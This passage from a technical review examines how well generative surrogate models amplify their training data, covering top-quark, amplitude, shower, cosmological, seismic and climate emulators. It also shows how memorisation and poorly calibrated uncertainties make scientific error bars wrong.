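The method can easily identify a poor surrogate, because D more than doubles when G falls from 1 to 0.1 and triples when G falls from 0.1 to 0.01. But it can hardly distinguish a G of 10 from a G of 100. Once the surrogate's error is small, nearly all the distance comes from the chance error of the training set. This error varies by about 30% from one training set to another, far more than the 4% difference between the last few rows. A larger reference set would lower the whole curve and allow physicists to measure a larger G, but it would have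 to consist of new simulator events.

The method is also unreliable when a surrogate memorises, because it uses the training set as the reference. In the earlier example, ten million events replayed from a training set of 100,000 had a KS distance of about 0.0003 from that set. This is below the value in the last row of the table, so the method would give unlimited amplification, even though such a small distance is a sign of copying. Partial memorisation is harder to notice because it may lower D just enough to make an inaccurate surrogate look accurate.

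A held-out set of the same size as the training set solves this problem. Its expected distance from the replayed events is 0.0039, which correctly gives G = 1. This takes 100,000 extra events, which is feasible for showers and far fewer than the millions needed to measure a large G.

### One ring, two amplification factors

Bahl and colleagues also tried the differential method on the rings, with 1,000 training points and up to ten million generated ones. In two dimensions, G was about 22 when the observable was the radius alone, but they found no amplification when it was the classifier's output or the exact density ratio. Both results are valid, because the network had learned the distribution of radii very well but had made errors in the angles, which do not affect the radius. In four dimensions, they found no amplification even with the radius.

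They then tried to improve the two-dimensional sample by removing every point where the classifier estimated a density ratio outside 0.95 to 1.05. G measured with the classifier rose, but the distance measured with the exact density ratio hardly changed, because the classifier was imperfect. Using the same classifier to select events and then grade them can therefore make a surrogate look better than it is.

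### Top-quark pairs

Bahl and colleagues then applied both methods to the three top-quark surrogates mentioned earlier, which were trained on 500,000 events with no additional jets. They also tested versions trained on about 200,000 events with four additional jets. All use flow matching, but one is a standard transformer, while L-GATr and the LLoCa-Transformer have built-in Lorentz symmetry, the symmetry of special relativity. The researchers trained ten networks of each type and examined top-quark pairs with a combined mass between 2 and 2.2 TeV, a rare, high-energy part of the distribution.

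| Collisions | Averaging method | Differential method |
|---|---|---|
| No extra jets, all events | Not applicable | About 0.1 with Lorentz symmetry, 0.01 without |
| No extra jets, 2 to 2.2 TeV | Slightly above 1 for the best network | About 2 for the best network |
| Four extra jets, all events | Not applicable | No amplification |
| Four extra jets, 2 to 2.2 TeV | About 10 | About 5 |

The averaging method does not apply to all events as a single region, because the share of events in it is always 1.

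A surrogate can therefore be worth much less than its training set overall but more in a rare region. With no extra jets, about 400 of the 500,000 training events fall in the mass range, so the count has a chance error of 5%. With four extra jets, only about 40 of the 200,000 do, and the error is 16%. This sparser training set is easier to improve on, which probably explains part of the higher G. A factor of 10 means the surrogate predicts the share of events in the mass range about as well as 400 true events in that range would, to within about 5%.

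The results for collisions without extra jets are more reliable, because Bahl and colleagues had eight million held-out events to confirm them. For four extra jets, the held-out set was no larger than the training set, and its error in the mass range was also about 16%, too large to confirm that the surrogate's error was only 5%. The factor of 10 is therefore based on the spread between ten networks.

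The differential results are also imprecise. For four extra jets in the mass range, the text of Bahl and colleagues' paper gives about 5, while a table in its appendix gives 12, 10 and infinity for the three networks. For all events without extra jets, the text gives 0.01 and 0.1, while the table gives lower values, between 0.0004 and 0.05. These figures support the same broad conclusion, but none is precise enough to set the size of an error bar.

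The two methods are also meant to give different results. A surrogate that puts the right number of events between 2 and 2.2 TeV but gets the angles between their jets wrong would have a high averaging G and a low differential G. Bahl and colleagues recommend choosing the measure to suit the analysis. The averaging method is sufficient for an analysis that only counts events in that mass range, while the differential method is more relevant if physicists give every feature of the events to a classifier.

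### When the stated uncertainty is too small

The averaging method is only as accurate as the uncertainties it uses. If a surrogate's estimated error is half its true error, the surrogate appears to be worth four times as many events as it really is. The uncertainties therefore have to be calibrated, so that a 68% interval, for example, contains the true value 68% of the time.

Bieringer, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Generative Machine Learning for Bayesiamplification*, tested this coverage on another two-dimensional ring. Its density is zero inside a radius of 4, rises steeply just outside it and then falls off slowly. They drew five independent training sets of 10,000 points and trained small flow-matching networks on each. They compared two ways of finding the distribution over weights:

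- Variational inference fits a separate Gaussian to each weight during training.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from a trained network and takes many small random steps, keeping sets of weights that fit the data well.

For each of five training sets, they generated points from up to 50 draws of the weights and counted the points in each histogram bin. The spread of the counts gave an interval for each bin, and they measured the bin's coverage as the fraction of training sets whose interval contained the true value. With five training sets, this fraction can take only six values, so they averaged the coverage over the bins.

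With 40,000 bins, the average coverage of the variational network was almost perfect. But just outside the ring's sharp edge, between radii of 4 and 5, its intervals contained the true value far too rarely. The network had smoothed the edge, generating too few points below a radius of 4.5 and too many between 4.5 and 5. Farther out, its intervals were slightly too wide, which offset the low coverage near the edge in the average. The Monte Carlo version's intervals were well calibrated at the edge and slightly too wide elsewhere.

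To convert the uncertainties into an equivalent sample size, Bieringer and colleagues calculate

(average count)² / (variance of the count)

for each bin and add the results. For independent events, the variance of a count equals its average, so the formula returns the number of events. They chose it because uncertainties that are too wide then make the surrogate look worse, which is the safer error.

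They checked these sizes by drawing that many points from the true ring and comparing their histogram with the exact distribution. With more than about 1,000 bins, the Monte Carlo network's average histogram was as accurate as its estimated size implied. The variational network was overconfident, and its histogram was clearly less accurate than its estimated size implied, so that estimate was too high. Average coverage would not have revealed this, so coverage has to be checked separately in different regions, especially near sharp edges.

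Even for the well-calibrated network, G depended strongly on the number of bins. It grew by about 0.012 per bin and passed 1 only at around 100 bins. With 40,000 bins, or one training point for every four bins on average, it exceeded 100.

Overconfidence remains common. In *NAE, Statistically* (2026), a Bayesian network learned a two-dimensional test density, and its intervals contained the true density too rarely in every region examined. The problem was generally worse away from the peaks, where there were fewer training points.

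### Calibrating with few true events

Bieringer and colleagues needed the true distribution both to test the coverage and to choose the settings that control the width of the intervals. Diefenbacher and colleagues describe the dilemma this creates for surrogates. Generating several sets of events from the same model takes little computation, but comparing them reveals only the variation from repeated sampling. Comparing the model with several sets of events from the simulator would reveal every kind of error, but a surrogate is useful because those events take so much computation to produce.

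One compromise is to calibrate the surrogate where true events are available and assume that the calibration holds elsewhere. *Emulating compact binary population synthesis simulations with uncertainty quantification and model comparison* (Ray, 2025) did this for a simulator of how pairs of stars become pairs of black holes. The simulator had been run for 20 combinations of two physical parameters, and Ray left one out of the training data. On that combination, a Bayesian normalising flow, with weights sampled by a Monte Carlo method, was better calibrated than an ensemble of hundreds of flows trained on different subsets of the data.

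Ray also used a held-out combination to test amplification. Among 10,000 simulated pairs, only about ten were both heavy and very unequal in mass, too few to show how their spins were distributed. A flow trained on the other combinations predicted this distribution reasonably well when checked against a new run of a million pairs. The extra information came from simulations with similar parameters. This is encouraging for surrogates that take an input, but the held-out combination lay inside the grid of parameters, so the test provides little evidence about values outside it.

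Ray points out that poor coverage can have two causes. The intervals may be too narrow, or the predictions may be biased because the sampling became stuck around a poor set of weights. Widening the intervals fixes only the first problem and would not, for example, have restored the sharp edge of the ring.

### Learning an amplitude instead of a density

Physicists can avoid part of the problem by replacing a smaller piece of the simulation. The probability that a collision produces particles with given momenta depends on the square of its scattering amplitude, which physicists calculate from quantum theory. This calculation can be very slow for complicated collisions. An amplitude surrogate learns to predict the squared amplitude from the momenta, and the ordinary programs still run the rest of the simulation.

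Bahl, Plehn and Revelli (2026), in *Generative Amplification with Surrogate Monte Carlo*, measured G for such surrogates. They trained versions of L-GATr on 10,000, 100,000 and one million points for collisions that produce a Z boson and between one and four gluons. They did not need to generate new events. Instead, they took events from the true distribution and gave each one a weight,

w = (surrogate's squared amplitude) / (true squared amplitude)

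The weighted events follow the surrogate's distribution. The weight is also the exact density ratio, so the differential method no longer needs a classifier.

They focused on Z bosons with very high transverse momentum (momentum at right angles to the beam). Even the largest training set contained only a few such events. The table gives results for the surrogates trained on a million points.

| Particles produced | Training points in the tail | n_equiv, averaging | n_equiv, differential | G, averaging | G, differential |
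|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z and one gluon | 3 | 60,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 | 2,670 |
| Z and two gluons | 4 | 660,000 | 110 | 165,000 | 28 |
| Z and four gluons | 7 | 560,000 | 2,000 | 80,000 | 290 |

These factors are enormous partly because they are divided by the number of training points in the tail, which is only three, four or seven. Three events determine a rate only to within about 60%, which is easy to improve on. The smaller training sets had no points in the tail, so G is undefined for them, although their surrogates also agreed well with the true distribution there. n_equiv is more informative than G in such cases. n_equiv also varied a lot between momentum ranges, and the two methods differ by a factor of 6,000 for two gluons, but even the lowest value in the table, 110, is far above the number of training points in the tail.

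The surrogate for a single gluon also worked far outside the range that its training points covered well. With the smaller training sets, that range ended at about 200 GeV, but the predicted rates stayed close to the true rates up to about 1,000 GeV.

L-GATr gained much less when generating whole top-quark events. Bahl, Plehn and Revelli explain that a generative network has to simultaneously learn the amplitude, the space of possible momenta, the distribution of quarks and gluons inside the proton, and the cuts that select events. The hardest of these limits its accuracy. An amplitude surrogate learns only one smooth function and leaves the rest, including the sharp edges that cuts create, to programs that compute it exactly.

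The training data for an amplitude surrogate are also more informative than those for a generative network, because each training point comes with the exact value of the function there. Three exact points, for example, determine a parabola everywhere. A training event for a generative network shows only that the simulator produced an event there. The network has to infer the density from the number of nearby events, which varies by chance.

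Exact values also make it easier to learn and check uncertainties. The networks predict both the logarithm of the squared amplitude, A, and an uncertainty, σ, by minimising

(A_predicted − A_true)² / 2σ² + log σ

A large σ reduces the first term but increases the second, so the best σ equals the typical size of the error. If σ is well calibrated, the errors on held-out points divided by σ should follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Bahl, Plehn and Revelli found the agreement good enough for their purpose for the four-gluon surrogate trained on 100,000 points.

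This σ covers only part of the error. *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* (Bahl, Elmer and colleagues, 2024) treats it as the systematic part and separately estimates the part due to limited training data, using Bayesian networks or ensembles whose members are trained to differ from one another. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (Bahl, Elmer and colleagues, 2025), the learned uncertainties also identified gaps and numerical noise in the training data. *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes* (Bahl, Braun and colleagues, 2026) also improves the surrogate where it is least accurate.

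The measurements of G for amplitude surrogates still relied on test sets of a million points, but checking such a surrogate's basic accuracy takes far fewer. A thousand held-out points, each with an exact answer, would be enough to estimate the typical size of its errors to within a few per cent if the errors are roughly Gaussian. Testing on these points would also show whether the surrogate had memorised its training points and failed between them.

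The approach only works when the slow step calculates a definite number. A Geant4 shower is random, so the same incoming particle gives a different shower each time and there is no single correct output to learn. Surrogates for detector simulation still have to learn a probability density, and estimates of their worth depend on calibrated uncertainties or held-out showers.

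## What happens to a scientific result when the surrogate has memorised?

A scientific result calculated with a memorising surrogate can be right on average and still have a badly wrong error bar. The stated error is usually too small, because physicists calculate it from the number of generated events, although the information comes only from the training set. The problem is worst for rare events, because the training set contains few of them.

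### The arithmetic of false precision

Suppose 1% of a simulator's events fall in some region. A training set of 100,000 events has about 1,000 there, so its estimate of the share has a relative statistical error of about 3%. A surrogate that generates ten million events by copying from the training set puts about 100,000 in the region. The standard formula then gives an error of 0.3%, but the real error is still about 3%, because all 100,000 are copies of the same 1,000 events.

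If the error bar is ten times too small, an interval that should contain the true share 68% of the time contains it only 8% of the time. Chance alone would produce an apparent discrepancy of at least five standard deviations, the usual threshold for announcing a discovery, 62% of the time.

According to Matchev and colleagues, the training set's statistical error becomes a systematic error of the surrogate, and generating more events does not reduce it. Bieringer and colleagues saw such errors in their shower surrogate, where chance fluctuations in the 1,000 training showers reappeared as excesses and deficits in the learned distributions.

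The harm also depends on the other errors in the result. For example, a physicist might compare the predicted share with the share among recorded collisions and calculate an interval for the difference.

| Recorded collisions | How often a nominal 68% interval contains the true difference |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 66% |
| 100,000 | 52% |
| 1 million | 25% |
| Unlimited | 8% |

With 10,000 collisions, the measurement error hides the surrogate's error, but with a million, the simulation limits the result. Physicists also most need extra simulated events when the dataset is that large.

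A surrogate that generalises can have the same problem to a lesser degree. The standard formula underestimates its error by a factor of √(1 + n_gen/n_equiv), where n_gen is the number of events it generates and n_equiv is the number of true events it is equivalent to. If a surrogate equivalent to 400,000 true events generates ten million, the factor is about 5.

### Measuring the density of the universe from copied maps

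Pan and Kern tested how memorisation affects a scientific estimate. They trained diffusion models on maps of neutral hydrogen from the CAMELS simulations, using 64 to 32,768 maps and networks of three sizes. Every training run had 200,000 steps of 32 maps, so the networks processed each map 100,000 times with the smallest training set and about 195 times with the largest. The results therefore partly reflect the number of repetitions.

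To detect copies, they compressed each map to 6,697 numbers that retain 98% of the variation in the largest training set. They then found each generated map's highest cosine similarity to any training map. Their novelty score is the share of generated maps below the 95th percentile of training-to-training similarity. (They write the score as G, but it is unrelated to the amplification factor.)

The middle-sized network's novelty score rose from 0.338 with 512 training maps to 1 with 1,024. The largest network's score rose from 0.174 to 0.836 over the same range, so larger networks needed more maps to stop copying. A perfect surrogate would score about 0.95, and related slices in the training set may have made the score too lenient.

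The usual checks did not reveal the copying. With 64 and 256 training maps, the power spectrum and histogram of pixel values of the generated maps were nearly correct, even though their median similarity to the nearest training map was 0.9997 and 0.994 respectively. Agreement was worse with 1,024 training maps, where the copying had stopped, and improved again with 4,096 or more. A cosmologist choosing among these surrogates by their power spectra could therefore have preferred one that copied.

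For the parameter estimates, Pan and Kern trained separate models that take two inputs, the density of matter and the strength of its clustering. They generated 64 maps for each of 32 held-out combinations of these inputs. A second network, trained on real simulations, estimated the matter density from every map. For each combination, the central 68% of the estimates formed an interval, and these intervals should contain the input density in about 22 of the 32 cases.

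| Training maps | Generated maps | 68% intervals containing the requested density |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | Near-copies of training maps | 9 of 32 |
| 1,024 | New, but with a third of the large-scale power missing | 15 of 32 |
| 4,096 | New and more accurate | 25 of 32 |
| 32,768 | New and more accurate | 24 of 32 |
| Real maps | – | 27 of 32 |

The surrogate trained on 64 maps had almost no bias on average. But for each requested density, it returned nearly the same training map 64 times, so the estimates barely varied and the intervals were about 2.5 times narrower than those for real maps. Its 95% intervals contained the requested density in only 16 of 32 cases, compared with all 32 for real maps.

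The narrow intervals probably explain only part of the failure. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, intervals 2.5 times narrower would reduce the count from 27 to about 14, but it fell to 9. The centres of the intervals were probably also less accurate, as expected if each copied map came from a universe with a slightly different density.

Pan and Kern also varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the requested parameters influence the generated map. Coverage was at most 17 of 32 at every setting they tried, so adjusting the scale could not compensate for too little training data.

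With 1,024 training maps, the surrogate no longer copied, so it would have passed a novelty test. But its estimates were too low when the requested density was high, and its 95% intervals contained the right value in only 19 cases. With 4,096 or more training maps, coverage at the 68% level was close to that of real maps, but coverage at the 95% level was lower even with 32,768.

Pan and Kern caution that they studied one simulation suite, one type of map and one parameter, with a single training set for each configuration. They chose the matter density because their second network explained 90% of its variance, compared with 68% for the strength of clustering and at most 42% for the parameters that describe energy from stars and black holes. The novelty scores come from models without inputs, so they do not show exactly where the models used for the parameter estimates stopped copying. The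 drop from 27 to 9 is much too large to be chance, but the difference between 24 and 27 could be.

### Calibration against the wrong simulator

The intervals in this experiment are simpler than those of a full cosmological analysis. In simulation-based inference, a network learns from many pairs of parameters and simulated maps, then converts an observed map into a range of plausible parameters. *Learning cosmic web environments with diffusion models* gives the number of simulations required as 1,000 to 10,000 or more, which is why cosmologists would like to use surrogates for this task.

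The standard check, as Diefenbacher and colleagues explain, is to measure the coverage of these ranges on many pairs of parameters and simulated data. If the pairs come from a memorising surrogate, the network can pass with ranges that are right for the surrogate's artificially uniform maps but too narrow for the real simulator.

Test pairs from the simulator avoid this problem, and a few are enough to detect a severe failure. With 32 simulations, the standard error on a measured coverage of 68% is about 8 percentage points, so the 28% that Pan and Kern found would be easy to detect. Confirming that coverage is within 2 percentage points of 68% would take more than 500 simulations.

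### Reconstructions from partial observations

Scientists also use generative models to fill in what an instrument could not measure. For example, cosmologists reconstruct maps of dark matter from distorted galaxy images, and geophysicists infer the structure of rock from seismic waves. Many structures could explain the same data, so the generative model acts as a prior, which specifies how plausible each structure was before the measurement.

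Siahkoohi and Sabeddu (2026), in *On the role of memorization in learned priors for geophysical inverse problems*, show what happens if the prior contains only its training examples. Let y be the measurement, F(x) the measurement that structure x would produce without noise, and γ the standard deviation of the noise. Each training example x_n then receives a probability proportional to

exp(−|F(x_n) − y|² / 2γ²)

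All other structures have probability zero. The reconstruction has become a search through the training set for the examples that best fit the data.

More precise data can make this problem worse. Suppose the surrogate has memorised the ten training values from the start of the report, and an instrument measures a new value directly as 0.45, with an error of 0.1. The memorised prior gives a 79% probability to the training value 0.3 and about 11% each to 0.2 and 0.7. If the error falls to 0.03, practically all the probability goes to 0.3, which is now five standard deviations from the measurement. With the correct prior, the reconstruction would be 0.45 ± 0.03.

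If the prior has memorised the training examples less exactly, it gives each one a small width, so the data can move the reconstruction slightly. With a width of 0.01, the reconstruction here moves from 0.3 to 0.315.

Siahkoohi and Sabeddu then tested diffusion models on simulated seismic data. They described each underground structure with 100 numbers and simulated waves travelling from 15 sources at the surface to 196 receivers below. They counted a sample as a copy if its distance to the nearest training example was less than half its average distance to the others.

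| Training examples | Copies without seismic data | Copies among reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 200 | 83% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Less than 1% | 0% |

The seismic data moved many samples away from the training examples, but not enough to correct for memorisation in the model trained on 50. With 200 training examples, only 5% of the reconstructions were copies, although 83% of samples from the prior were. A low copy rate among reconstructions therefore does not show that the prior is sound.

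Unlike in the cosmological example, the uncertainty was too large. With 50 training examples, the standard deviation of the reconstructions reached 1.5 in places, while the actual error stayed below 0.8. Different samples had settled on different training examples, so their spread reflected the gaps between those examples. The test structure probably contributed to this, because it was the average of three training examples and lay between them. Since memorisation can make error bars either too small or too large, multiplying them all by a fixed factor would not correct for it in general.

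### Why rare events suffer first

A training set of 100,000 events contains, on average, one event of a type that occurs once in 100,000, and has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains none and the surrogate replays it, ten million generated events will also contain none. The standard formula then gives a 95% upper limit of 3 in ten million, although the true rate is 33 times higher. If the training set contains three such events, the surrogate produces about 300 in ten million, with a stated error of only 17, where the simulator would produce about 100.

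A surrogate that replays its training events also cannot generate events more extreme than those in the training set. Ten million new simulator events would include, on average, about 100 with a higher energy than any of the 100,000 training events, but the surrogate would generate none. Since diffusion models tend to copy isolated events first, a surrogate may generalise well for common events and still replay training events in the tail.

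Weather and climate research has the most evidence on the tails of distributions, though little of it tests for copying. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, compared three climate surrogates, known as emulators, with their training data. In the physical model SHiELD, the 99th percentile of summer temperature anomalies over land was 13% higher than in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. Two emulators trained on SHiELD reproduced most of this excess, with values 9% and 10% above ERA5. The third, trained on ERA5, stayed within 4% of it.

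These extremes are not very rare, however, since thirty summers contain about 28 days above the 99th percentile at each location. The same emulators retained only 17% to 23% of the influence of rainfall on later evaporation in summer, because they do not track soil moisture. They could therefore get single hot days right and still misrepresent droughts that build up over weeks.

In *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches*, Legasa, Doury and colleagues (2026) trained two diffusion models to turn large-scale weather patterns into detailed rainfall maps of France. Across all wet days, both models matched the distribution of average rainfall to within about 1 mm, even at the 99.9th percentile. But on the day with the highest rainfall at any single point, more than 250 mm, all 1,000 of the better model's maps fell short, by up to 51 mm after averaging over neighbouring points.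 Since this was the most extreme of about 35,000 days, even a perfect surrogate might not have reached it in 1,000 attempts. The result still shows that matching the overall distribution, even in its tail, does not guarantee a correct range for a particular input.

Withholding extreme events from training tests the tail more directly. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained StormGen on 268 storms in Texas. The storms it generated were about as far from the training set as held-out storms were. In a second test, they removed the 96 most extreme storm periods from the data, retrained the model and used it to continue each one from its initial rainfall. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity.

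This is good evidence that a generative model can go beyond its training data, although the opening rainfall and a request for an extreme storm strongly guided its output. The result does not show how often such storms occur, so Tsao and colleagues recommend counting generated storms as scenarios, not as additional years of record. A thousand continuations of one storm can help engineers test a drainage system, but they cannot establish that the storm occurs once a century.

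Some researchers use generated samples to estimate frequencies. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) fits extreme-value statistics to a sample of 10,560 from a climate emulator and reports "well-constrained uncertainty". An interval based on the size of that sample covers only sampling error, not errors that the emulator learned from a much shorter record. The emulator may still add information, because it also learns from ordinary days how weather develops, and a sequence of ordinary changes can produce a new extreme. Retraining it on different parts of the record would show how much the estimated frequencies depend on which years it learned from.

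Developers can also give rare events more weight in training. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) reports that changing the sampling and loss weighting, and using several denoisers, improved the tails of an emulator with 3 km resolution. If the training data contain few extreme events, the added weight could lead the model to memorise them, because the theory of Favero and colleagues implies that a model should copy more heavily weighted events sooner.

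### Validation in production at ATLAS

The ATLAS experiment already uses surrogates on a large scale. According to *AtlFast3* (2021), ATLAS's fast simulation needs 20% of the processor time of Geant4, and ATLAS was using it to produce 7 billion events for analyses of the collider's second run. The simulation combines GANs with an older method that describes showers by fitted formulas. *Software and computing for Run 3 of the ATLAS experiment* (2024) explains that ATLAS compares both methods with Geant4 and uses whichever performs best for a particle's type, energy and direction. Geant4 still simulates the inner detector.

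For most quantities used in analyses, the fast simulation agrees with Geant4 to within a few per cent. In a region containing 10% of a 7-billion-event sample, the statistical error would be about 0.004%, so a 2% disagreement with Geant4 would be more than 500 times larger. An analysis therefore has to correct the disagreement or include it as a systematic uncertainty, which does not shrink as ATLAS generates more events.

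The design also limits the damage copied showers could do. The surrogate replaces only the showers, so any copies would appear in new combinations in each collision. But any chance error in the training showers would still affect every collision in the same way.

This matters most at high energies, where training data are scarce. Bieringer and colleagues report that ATLAS uses 300 GANs, each for one slice of the detector. At the highest energies, they report only 1,000 training events. The networks also learn from tens of thousands of showers at lower energies, which should reduce the error if showers change smoothly with energy.

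Unusual showers are harder to learn from so few examples. High-energy hadrons, for instance, sometimes interact late in the calorimeter or pass through it without interacting. If one in 1,000 did so at the highest energy, there would be a 37% chance that the surrogate's 1,000 training events at that energy included none. Measuring the one-in-1,000 rate to within 10% would take about 100,000 Geant4 showers.
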